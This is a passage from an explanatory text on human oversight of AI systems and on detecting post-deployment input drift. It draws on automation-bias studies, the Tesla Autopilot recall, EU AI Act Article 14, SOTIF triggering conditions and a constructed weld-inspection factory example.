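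Crootof and her co-authors call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to a machine and expect the strengths of both, without considering poor interfaces, bad handoffs and inadequate training. Crootof and her colleagues want regulators to set rules for the whole system of person and machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and the law can then make that person a scapegoat.

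A written scope should therefore describe the job in enough detail for someone at another site to reproduce it or notice that they can't.

| What to record | Questions to answer | Factory B (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What should this person achieve, and what is someone else's responsibility? | Sort true alarms from false ones; no responsibility for unflagged welds |
| Training | What can they judge without the system? | Two days on the screen, no experience as a weld inspector |
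| Workload | How many cases, how fast, alongside what other duties? | 1,080 flags in 24 hours, or one every 80 seconds, while loading parts |
| Order of judgement | Do they decide before or after they see the output? | After |
| Display | What do they see, and what does the screen leave out? | A photograph and a red lamp, with no mark on the suspect area |
| Power to override | Who can overrule the system, and how much effort does it take? | One button dismisses a flag; confirming it needs a supervisor's signature |

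B's buttons would encourage even conscientious operators to dismiss alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. At B, confirming an alarm takes the extra effort, so operators would probably be pushed towards rejecting the system's output rather than accepting it. Making both choices equally easy would be a small change.

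### How to measure what people do with the output

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice (commission) and missing a problem because the system did not flag it (omission). The opposite problem is disuse, which false alarms often cause. B's operators would see eleven false alarms for every true one, so they would get constant practice in dismissing flags.

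Measuring automation bias is harder than defining it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with radiology residents, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure is simple, but it also counts residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a prediction from a real AI model. An answer was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

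The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If experts who were initially right saw a wrong prediction in one-fifth of all assisted judgements, 7% of the total would mean that they gave in to the AI in 35% of those cases. People also change their minds without advice, and the experiment had no second unassisted round to measure how often.

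*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes two measures of reliance, each calculated only over the relevant cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong and receive correct advice switch to it. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right and receive wrong advice keep their original answer. A worker who always follows the advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, while one who always ignores it does the reverse.

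Both measures require people to record a judgement before they see the advice, and doing so may change how they behave. *Trusting the Tool* lists this step as a way to reduce over-reliance. A factory that measures its operators this way but shows them the flag first in daily work may therefore underestimate their over-reliance.

For numerical estimates there is a further bias, anchoring, in which the first figure someone sees pulls their own estimate towards it. Researchers measure it with the weight of advice:

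weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an inspector judges a pore to be 2 millimetres long, the system gives 4, and the inspector settles on 3, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the inspector ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. In earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people usually moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54%. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first one, and more under time pressure.

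A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better one. It becomes a mistake when the advice is much worse than the person's own judgement, as it might be for B's aluminium welds, which the model wasn't trained on.

Dismissed true alarms are easier to measure at a factory, where a second inspector can re-examine a random sample of dismissed welds. If B's operators dismiss all 990 false alarms and 27 true ones, 2.7% of the dismissed welds are defective, so a sample of 300 would contain about eight. That would reveal the problem, but the owner would need a larger sample to know its size. Measuring loss of skill requires a separate test in which people work without the system, before they start using it and again at intervals.

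### What happens when the advice is wrong

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

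| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't show how it would appear in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, its error rate was far above that of real products, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done without one.

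The error rate has a direct bearing on reuse. If advice is wrong in a share e of cases, overall accuracy is

(1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice

For the inexperienced radiologists, this gives 62% when 30% of the suggestions are wrong and 77% when 5% are. The calculation assumes they would follow wrong advice equally often in both situations. They might trust a system more if it rarely failed, and then each failure would do more harm. A habit of following the model may therefore do very little harm at factory A but much more at factory B if the model makes more errors there, even if people behave identically at both.

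*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that included the missing comparison with unassisted work. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This suggests that experience can protect people completely from some false alarms, but the evidence is weak because there were so few readers.

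Errors of omission are easier to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so this drop, too, is probably larger than a clinic would see. It corresponds to a fall in u in the formula for combined detection.

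Some evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and those of the nine that did the same found much weaker effects. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about and had no stake in. Motivation probably explains part of the difference, but Dratsch's radiologists were doing a familiar task and still followed the wrong suggestions.

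### Do people lose the skill?

People who work with a system every day may do worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect polyps. They studied 19 endoscopists, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies. The centres used the software only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

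In the three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI and in 25.3% of those they did with it.

Detection with the software on was 2.9 percentage points higher than the later unassisted figure, but lower than before the software was introduced, though chance could explain the second difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a decline in unassisted performance may account for part of the benefit that randomised trials have attributed to such software. A site that wants to know whether a system helps therefore needs a measurement from before anyone used it.

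The cause of the fall is less certain. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but couldn't rule out that busier clinics or different patients lowered the rate.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

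| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the inexperienced group. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The result does not exclude a moderate loss, because the experienced group's odds of finding a polyp could have been from 24% lower to 12% higher.

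The two studies may both be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) also reports reassuring results from 53 endoscopists over three years. Those with high detection rates kept improving in their unassisted work, and those with low rates stayed about the same. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

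A factory whose camera breaks down for one shift is closer to the Polish situation. Factory A could ask its inspectors to take over, though their detection rate might be lower than it once was. Factory B's line operators have never inspected welds, so they lack the skill to take over.

### A good result from one way of working

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish breast screening trial. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with the highest, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

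Sánchez reports that, among 105,934 women, AI-supported readings caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), and the reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

These figures come from a trial in which a radiologist read every mammogram. A hospital could not rely on them if it let the same software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. A clinic where one radiologist already reads each mammogram could not expect to save 44% of the work, because the saving came from dropping second readings. If that clinic added the software and kept a single reader for all cases, including the riskiest, it would be working in a way the trial did not test.

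The form of the AI's output may matter as well. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a spot that the doctor can check quickly. Checking a full diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 on complex written cases scored 76%, against 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test whether the effort of checking explains why physicians gained so little, but it does show that even very good advice may not improve the decisions of the people who receive it.

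### Tesla's Autopilot: when drivers' behaviour became a defect

Tesla's Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. It was a Level 2 system, so the driver had to supervise it constantly. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was for controlled-access highways and fully attentive drivers, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and reported that in about a quarter of 106 crashes, the main factor appeared to be use of the system in conditions where it had limitations, such as rain, ice or certain types of road.

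In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles. According to the recall notice, the defect was that Autosteer's controls in some circumstances "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

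NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had identified 467 relevant crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

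Tesla carried out the recall but disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. It maintains that the driver is responsible, and it publishes figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without. Those figures are poor evidence of Autopilot's safety because people used it mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

The regulator opened another investigation, RQ24-009, into whether the update was adequate, and it was still open in late 2025. Cars with the update had still crashed, and drivers could reverse part of the update. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's ruling that the name Autopilot misled buyers, and in January 2026 Tesla stopped offering the feature on new cars in the US and Canada. Tesla still sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which does more of the driving and also depends on an attentive driver.

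In many of these crashes, Autosteer may have kept the car in its lane exactly as its engineers intended. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that safety has to cover the harm a system can do while it meets its specification, and this case supports her. Tesla had specified where Autosteer should be used and how drivers should behave, but its cars enforced neither well enough. The weld system could do better at little cost by not scoring a photograph when a light sensor detects glare, instead of relying on operators to remember a line in the manual.

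### What reduces over-reliance

Training or warning people does not reliably stop them from being misled by incorrect AI advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even when they had been told that the system was unreliable.

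*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. An outline around a suspected pore would meet that condition, since an inspector can check it in a second or two, but a paragraph about why the weld is probably sound would not. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully offset the harm.

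The most promising methods make people think before they accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis list this "cognitive forcing" and second opinions among the measures that improved reliance. They found that displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect. However, 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, and several used simulated AI, so the results may not hold for an inspector on a night shift.

Deciding first also takes time. If B's operators had to judge every weld before they saw the flag, they would have to examine all 10,000, and the flags would save no work. The owner could instead hide the output for a small random sample of welds each day and mix in photographs of known defects. This would keep operators in practice and measure their errors. Nobody seems to have tested this on weld inspection. Operators who knew about the planted photographs might also be more careful than usual, which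 would be a benefit.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, called automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

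Awareness of automation bias changes little by itself, as the trained physicians and the warned X-ray readers showed. A provider that only put a warning in the manual would have a weak case for compliance, because the article requires effective oversight and mentions the interface as a means to it. A screen on which disagreeing takes six clicks and agreeing takes one is hard to reconcile with a real ability to override the system.

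A more serious weakness is that Article 14 sets no measure of success and does not require anyone to test how often overseers catch a wrong output. Its wording on bias covers only excessive trust. Operators who dismiss 30% of true alarms know the system can be wrong and use their power to override it, yet they let defective welds through. The article also does not address the loss of unassisted skill. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* similarly criticises EU and British law for focusing on certain arrangements of human and machine that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

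The weld inspection system probably isn't high-risk, so its owner doesn't need to wait for a better law. The requirement of at least 98% sensitivity at factory B should apply to the model and the operators together. If the model flags 90% of defects and nobody checks the welds it passes, even perfect operators can't meet that requirement. If it flags 99%, operators can dismiss no more than one true alarm in a hundred.

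## How are new sources of perturbation found after deployment?

Suppose factory B starts using the weld inspection system in March, and the model detects 90% of defects there, as it did at factory A. In June, the steel supplier starts oiling its sheets to prevent rust. Oiled steel shines in photographs, and the model passes more defective welds. Nobody warns the people who run the camera, because the steel still meets its specification. The oil is a perturbation source, something that alters a system's inputs enough to change its outputs. The oiling began after the pre-deployment tests, so someone has to discover its effect while the line is running.

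### Where perturbations come from

It helps to sort perturbation sources by origin, because the origin largely determines who could notice the change first.

| Origin | Example at factory B (constructed) | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Low winter sun reaches the line | Line operators |
| Sensor and equipment | The camera lens slowly turns yellow | Maintenance staff |
| Upstream workflow | The supplier oils the steel | Purchasing department |
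| Population | A new order brings thinner parts with different defects | Production planners |
| Software update | New camera firmware sharpens every photograph | IT department |
| Deliberate attack | Someone alters parts or image files so that bad welds pass | Security staff, or nobody |

The last column does not include the engineers who maintain the model. If purchasing had to tell them before accepting a change from a supplier, they might learn about the oil sooner than any statistical test could detect it.

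*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch et al., 2024), a study by engineers at Bosch, describes two of these origins. One is sensor aging, which changes the data even if the road stays the same. The other is change on the road itself. When electric scooters arrived, many training sets contained none, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian.

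Workflow can matter as much as equipment. The medical news site MDedge reported that 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a trained photographer. Training is a plausible cause of the difference, though the patients may also have differed.

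A change in population can do harm even if every type of case was in the training data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that learning methods lower average error partly by allowing more mistakes on rare cases. If those cases become common, the error rate rises. This often happens when a hospital that treats veterans or rural patients adopts a system trained at a university hospital.

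A camera firmware update perturbs the model's inputs, but if the vendor's update replaces the model itself, the old test results are for a different system. Deliberate attacks differ from everything else in the table because an attacker can look for inputs that the monitoring will not detect. A monitor that reliably detects problems caused by sunlight may therefore fail to detect an attack.

### Triggering conditions

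The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken: ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF (ISO, 2022). It covers systems that work as designed but whose specification or performance isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but leaves cybersecurity to another standard.

The central concept is the triggering condition, a specific circumstance that sets off a chain of events. Abrecht and colleagues use the example of a new kind of road sign that requires drivers to stop. The sign is the triggering condition, and it exposes a weakness (a "functional insufficiency") in the car's neural network, which was never trained on similar signs. The network then misreads the sign (an "output insufficiency"), and the car may fail to stop, which is hazardous behaviour. But if the network mistakes the new sign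 for another one that also means stop, the car stops and there is no hazard.

Triggering conditions can be ordinary. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025) describes a highway sign that an emergency braking system mistakes for a vehicle ahead. A draft of the standard, ISO (2021), mentions a user who opens a door and accidentally blocks a sensor. At factory B, the oil is the triggering condition, the model's difficulty with reflections is the weakness, and a verdict of "good" on a cracked weld is the wrong output. That output becomes hazardous because nobody at B examines unflagged welds.

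Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers need to identify what triggered a wrong output, because very different triggers can cause the same error and need different remedies. A cracked weld may pass inspection because of oil on the weld, a dirty lens or a crack too thin for the camera to resolve, and cleaning the lens fixes only one of these problems.

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It aims to shrink the set of hazardous situations, including the unknown ones. Tests and experience on the road reveal unknown situations, and engineers can then change the system or restrict its use. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarizes the standard as requiring proof that the system is safe in known situations and sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. The 2022 edition added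 a clause that requires field monitoring after release, both to check the earlier risk estimates and to find new risks as the world changes.

Nobody can count situations that nobody has seen, but a formula by the statistician I. J. Good, who built on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough indication:

chance that the next error has a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / errors investigated

If B's engineers investigate 200 randomly chosen errors and 10 of them have a cause that occurred only once, the chance that the next error has a cause they haven't seen is about 5%. This estimate assumes that each cause stays as common as it was, so an estimate based on errors from April and May would not account for oil that arrives in June.

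Finding triggering conditions still depends heavily on experience. In a Munich master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) states that no mature method exists for identifying them systematically and proposes an ontology and a software tool to help.

### What observers found in Thai clinics

Some triggering conditions become obvious once somebody watches people use the system. Google built a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs of the eye. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. Over eight months, they repeatedly visited the clinics, observed eye screenings and interviewed nurses.

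Before the system arrived, nurses typically emailed an ophthalmologist several weeks' worth of normal-looking images and got the results one to two weeks later. The new system could give a result while the patient was still there. To keep it accurate, its designers had made it reject photographs below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

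That figure is a share of images, so the share of patients affected may have been larger. Suppose the system rejects a patient if the image of either eye is bad, and 20% of images are bad. If every patient with one bad image has two, the system rejects 20% of patients. If failures in the two eyes are independent, it rejects 36%.

The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or a day off. Nurses found this frustrating when they believed the eye was healthy, and some spent time retaking photographs. Slow internet added delays because the system processed images remotely. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of the day.

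In one sense the model worked as designed, since it gave no result for images outside its domain. The mistaken assumptions were about what a clinic could photograph and what would happen to patients whose images the system rejected. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that the American and European rules for such products focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients.

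The first remedy was a change to the study's protocol, not the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team had eye specialists review ungradable images together with the patient's records instead of referring those patients automatically, which saved some of them an unnecessary journey.

#### What later results added

The model's accuracy held up well in Thailand's national screening programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine sites. According to a review, *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who read the images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and about the same specificity. The programme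 referred 31.5% of patients, some of them still because their images were ungradable. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity and specificity would have learned little about the ungradable images.

This gap seems common in the field. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* examined 31 validation studies of systems with a named product or developer, most of which excluded ungradable images. In the studies that kept these images, the AI rejected more images than human graders did.

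In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated Google's system after a large deployment, using a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000. For severe or worse disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The system graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so Brant and colleagues put the rate of clinically important misses at zero. They recommend monitoring every algorithm of this kind after deployment and publishing the results. Their sample was less than 1% of the patients, which suggests that a useful audit need not be large.

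### Checking that inputs are inside the domain

The simplest automatic monitor compares each input with the written operational design domain. At factory B, a program would read the light sensor, measure the brightness of the photograph and the angle of the seam, look up the metal on the job sheet, and compare each value with its limit. It would send any weld outside the limits to a person and record why.

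Such a check takes few resources and is easy to understand, but it can find only conditions that someone listed, and nobody at B listed oil. It also depends on how accurately those conditions are measured. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. If a learned vision system decides whether there is fog, its errors about fog become errors about whether the car is inside its domain.

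Such an error can be dangerous even in a component that engineers do not treat as critical. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. This function had the lowest rating in the usual analysis of hardware and software faults, but the SOTIF analysis showed that it could lead to severe injury. Abbaspour and colleagues want developers to accept more unnecessary refusals in exchange for fewer wrong activations, and to compare different types of sensor.

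### Scoring how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution score is meant to find unusual inputs without a list of conditions. The network converts each photograph into a list of numbers z, its internal representation. Engineers calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (which describes how the numbers vary together) on the training photographs. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

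d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

A large distance means that the representation differs from the training examples by more than they normally vary. The engineers calculate the distance for ordinary photographs kept out of training and set the alarm threshold so that only, say, 1% of those photographs exceed it. The kernel-based domain described earlier gives a similar score from recorded operating conditions.

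At B's volume, a 1% false alarm rate means about 100 false alarms a day. If 20 welds a day are truly unusual and the monitor catches 16 of them, only about one alarm in seven is real. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more unusual welds.

The network may not represent the difference at all. The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. If every training photograph showed dry steel, the task did not require a feature that separates dry from oily surfaces. An oily weld could then have nearly the same representation as a dry one, so its distance would be small even though the reflection hides a crack.

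Engineers can test a detector by holding back some kinds of unusual input, but the measured error rate applies to future unusual inputs only if they resemble the kinds held back. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. In their work on deriving domains from data, Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because a neural detector in a safety-critical system would itself need assurance and its own operational design domain.

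### Testing for drift

A single oily weld may look normal even if a thousand of them look different from last month's. Drift tests therefore compare groups of inputs. One widely used test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, works on one measured property at a time, such as brightness:

1. Choose a reference group, such as all photographs from March.
2. For each brightness level, calculate the share of photographs darker than that level, in the reference group and in the new one.
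3. Find the largest gap D between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if D is larger than chance would normally produce.

For two groups of n photographs each, the limit at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 with 100 photographs per group and 0.019 with 10,000. At B's daily volume, the test would raise an alarm if the share of photographs darker than some level rose from 40% in March to 42% in June. A change that small may not affect the model. A team that tests 20 properties every day at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a day even if nothing changes.

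Suppose B replaces its lamps with bluer ones of the same brightness, and the software converts every photograph to grey before the model receives it. A test on the original colour photographs would show a large shift, but the model's inputs and errors could stay almost the same.

The reverse case, in which the oil reduces the model's sensitivity but not its specificity, is more dangerous. Many factories would monitor the number of flags because it is free and needs no labels. In March, the model flags 90 defective and 990 good welds a day, or 1,080 in total. If its sensitivity then falls from 90% to 50%, it flags 50 defective and 990 good welds, or 1,040 in total. The daily total varies by about 31 in either direction by chance, so a drop of 40 would not stand out on any single day.

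The drop would become clear over a few weeks, but its cause would still be unknown. If the model still works as well as before and the welders have halved the defect rate to 0.5%, it flags 45 defective and 995 good welds, which also makes 1,040. A manager could easily attribute the drop to better welding when the model had in fact begun to miss half the defects. Somebody has to examine welds to tell the two explanations apart.

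A drift test on inputs would also miss the stricter customer described earlier.

### Auditing a labelled sample

In an audit, inspectors examine a random sample of cases and the team compares their verdicts with the model's. The inspectors should not see the model's output first, or automation bias may affect their verdicts. An audit measures errors directly, so it avoids the ambiguity of the flag count.

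Random audits need many labels to find a rare error. Suppose B's inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen unflagged welds a day. In ten days, they should find about 3 defects if the model's sensitivity is 90%, and about 17 if it has fallen to 50%. The difference is clear, but by then the model has missed 400 more defective welds than it would have in March.

Inspectors can find problems faster if they sample more heavily where they expect them, for instance by examining 10% of welds made under glare and 1% of the rest. To estimate the total, the team counts each missed defect as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A defect found under glare then counts as 10 and any other as 100. The gain in speed depends on how well they guess where to look. If the oil affects welds in ordinary light, most of the extra inspections go to the wrong welds.

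Photographing a fixed set of defective parts at the start of every shift is an inexpensive addition. If the model used to detect 27 of 30 and now detects 20, something has probably happened to the camera, lamps or software. The set would not reveal the oil, since parts from a drawer have no fresh oil on them, but this limitation helps with diagnosis. If the results on the fixed parts stay the same while the daily audit gets worse, the engineers should look at the new parts, the people who weld them or the inspectors' standards.

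Audits also miss cases that never enter the sample. In the Thai clinics, an audit of graded images could have shown excellent accuracy while patients whose images were rejected were travelling to another clinic. The sample should therefore come from everyone who arrives for screening.

### Learning from incidents and near misses

People can report problems that no monitor was designed to measure. In a near miss at factory B, a cracked weld might pass the camera inspection and then fail a pressure test. Nobody has been injured, and the factory still has the part and its photograph.

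ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers* describes how engineers can learn from such an event in driving. They log the incident, analyse the scenario, and vary its parameters in simulation to find which ones matter. If their collection of scenarios cannot reproduce the event, they add a new scenario and export its context and triggering condition for others to use. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* recommends comparing the list of scenarios with data from vehicles in operation, to check that the list covers everything the vehicles have encountered.

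At factory B, an engineer could photograph the same cracked weld dry, with a little oil and with a lot, under two lamp settings. If the model detects the crack only when the weld is dry, the engineer has good evidence that oil is the cause. If it also misses the crack when the weld is dry, the oil may not be the cause.

Someone has to notice an error and have a reason to report it, so reports are better for showing that a problem exists than for measuring its size. If reports rise from five a month to fifteen, the problem may have tripled, or a new supervisor may have started asking for reports. Operators who trust the model too much will report few of its misses. Operators at B never see the misses, so the first report may come from a customer.

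### How well alarms predict a loss of performance

Evaluations of monitors often measure how well the monitors recognise unusual inputs, but factory operators need to know how often an alarm coincides with a real loss of performance, and how often performance falls without an alarm.

The aviation test by Christensen and colleagues, described earlier, illustrates the difference. A monitor built on the derived domains would have raised a false alarm at about half of the valid test points. Those were artificial points spread over a wide range, so the rate in ordinary flight could be much lower. The test also did not measure whether the collision avoidance system performed worse at the points outside the derived domain, so it gives no estimate of how well an alarm would predict an error.

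*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial system on 20,489 eyes in India. The system's developers had built it on photographs of dilated pupils, which experts normally take with table-top cameras in hospitals. In this study, field workers with little training went from house to house and photographed undilated pupils with handheld cameras.

The system's own quality check was unreliable. Only 59% of the eyes it rejected were ungradable, and it accepted 35% of the ungradable ones. The system flagged 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one. A system can therefore have a monitor and still perform poorly on the images it receives, though these figures alone do not show how many of the mistakes a better quality check would have prevented.

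The audit by Brant and colleagues found a much better result in the same country, with a different product and probably different conditions. Neither result would have been clear from the images alone. It seems reasonable to label more cases after a drift alarm, and to keep labelling some when there is no alarm.

### Deciding in advance what to measure

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for companies seeking approval for machine learning systems. A company should identify which data it needs to record for continuous safety assessment, which means checking safety while a system is in service. It should also define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. These objectives address the temptation, once a problem appears, to choose a measure that makes it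 look small.

EASA leaves the numbers to the applicant. Applied to factory B, the objectives might lead to a plan like this one.

| Assumption | Data to record (constructed) | Threshold for an investigation | Evaluation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light stays within the tested range | Light sensor reading for every photograph | More than 1% of readings out of range | One shift |
| The camera and software have not changed | Results on 30 fixed defective parts, 27 of them detected in March | Fewer than 25 detected | One shift |
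| The model misses few defects | Inspectors' verdicts on 300 random unflagged welds a day | More than 8 defects | Ten days |
| Operators act on true alarms | A second inspection of 300 random dismissed welds | More than 4 defects | One month |

The evaluation period matters as much as the threshold. In the audit of unflagged welds, a limit of 8 defects in ten days would cause a false alarm in fewer than one period in 100 and would almost always detect a fall in sensitivity to 50%. If sensitivity fell only to 80%, the model would miss twice as many defects as in March, but the audit would exceed the limit less than a quarter of the time. A longer period would make the audit more likely to detect this smaller fall, but more defective welds would leave the factory before the period ended. The owner has to choose the length of the period based on the cost of a missed defect, which no monitoring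 standard can provide.

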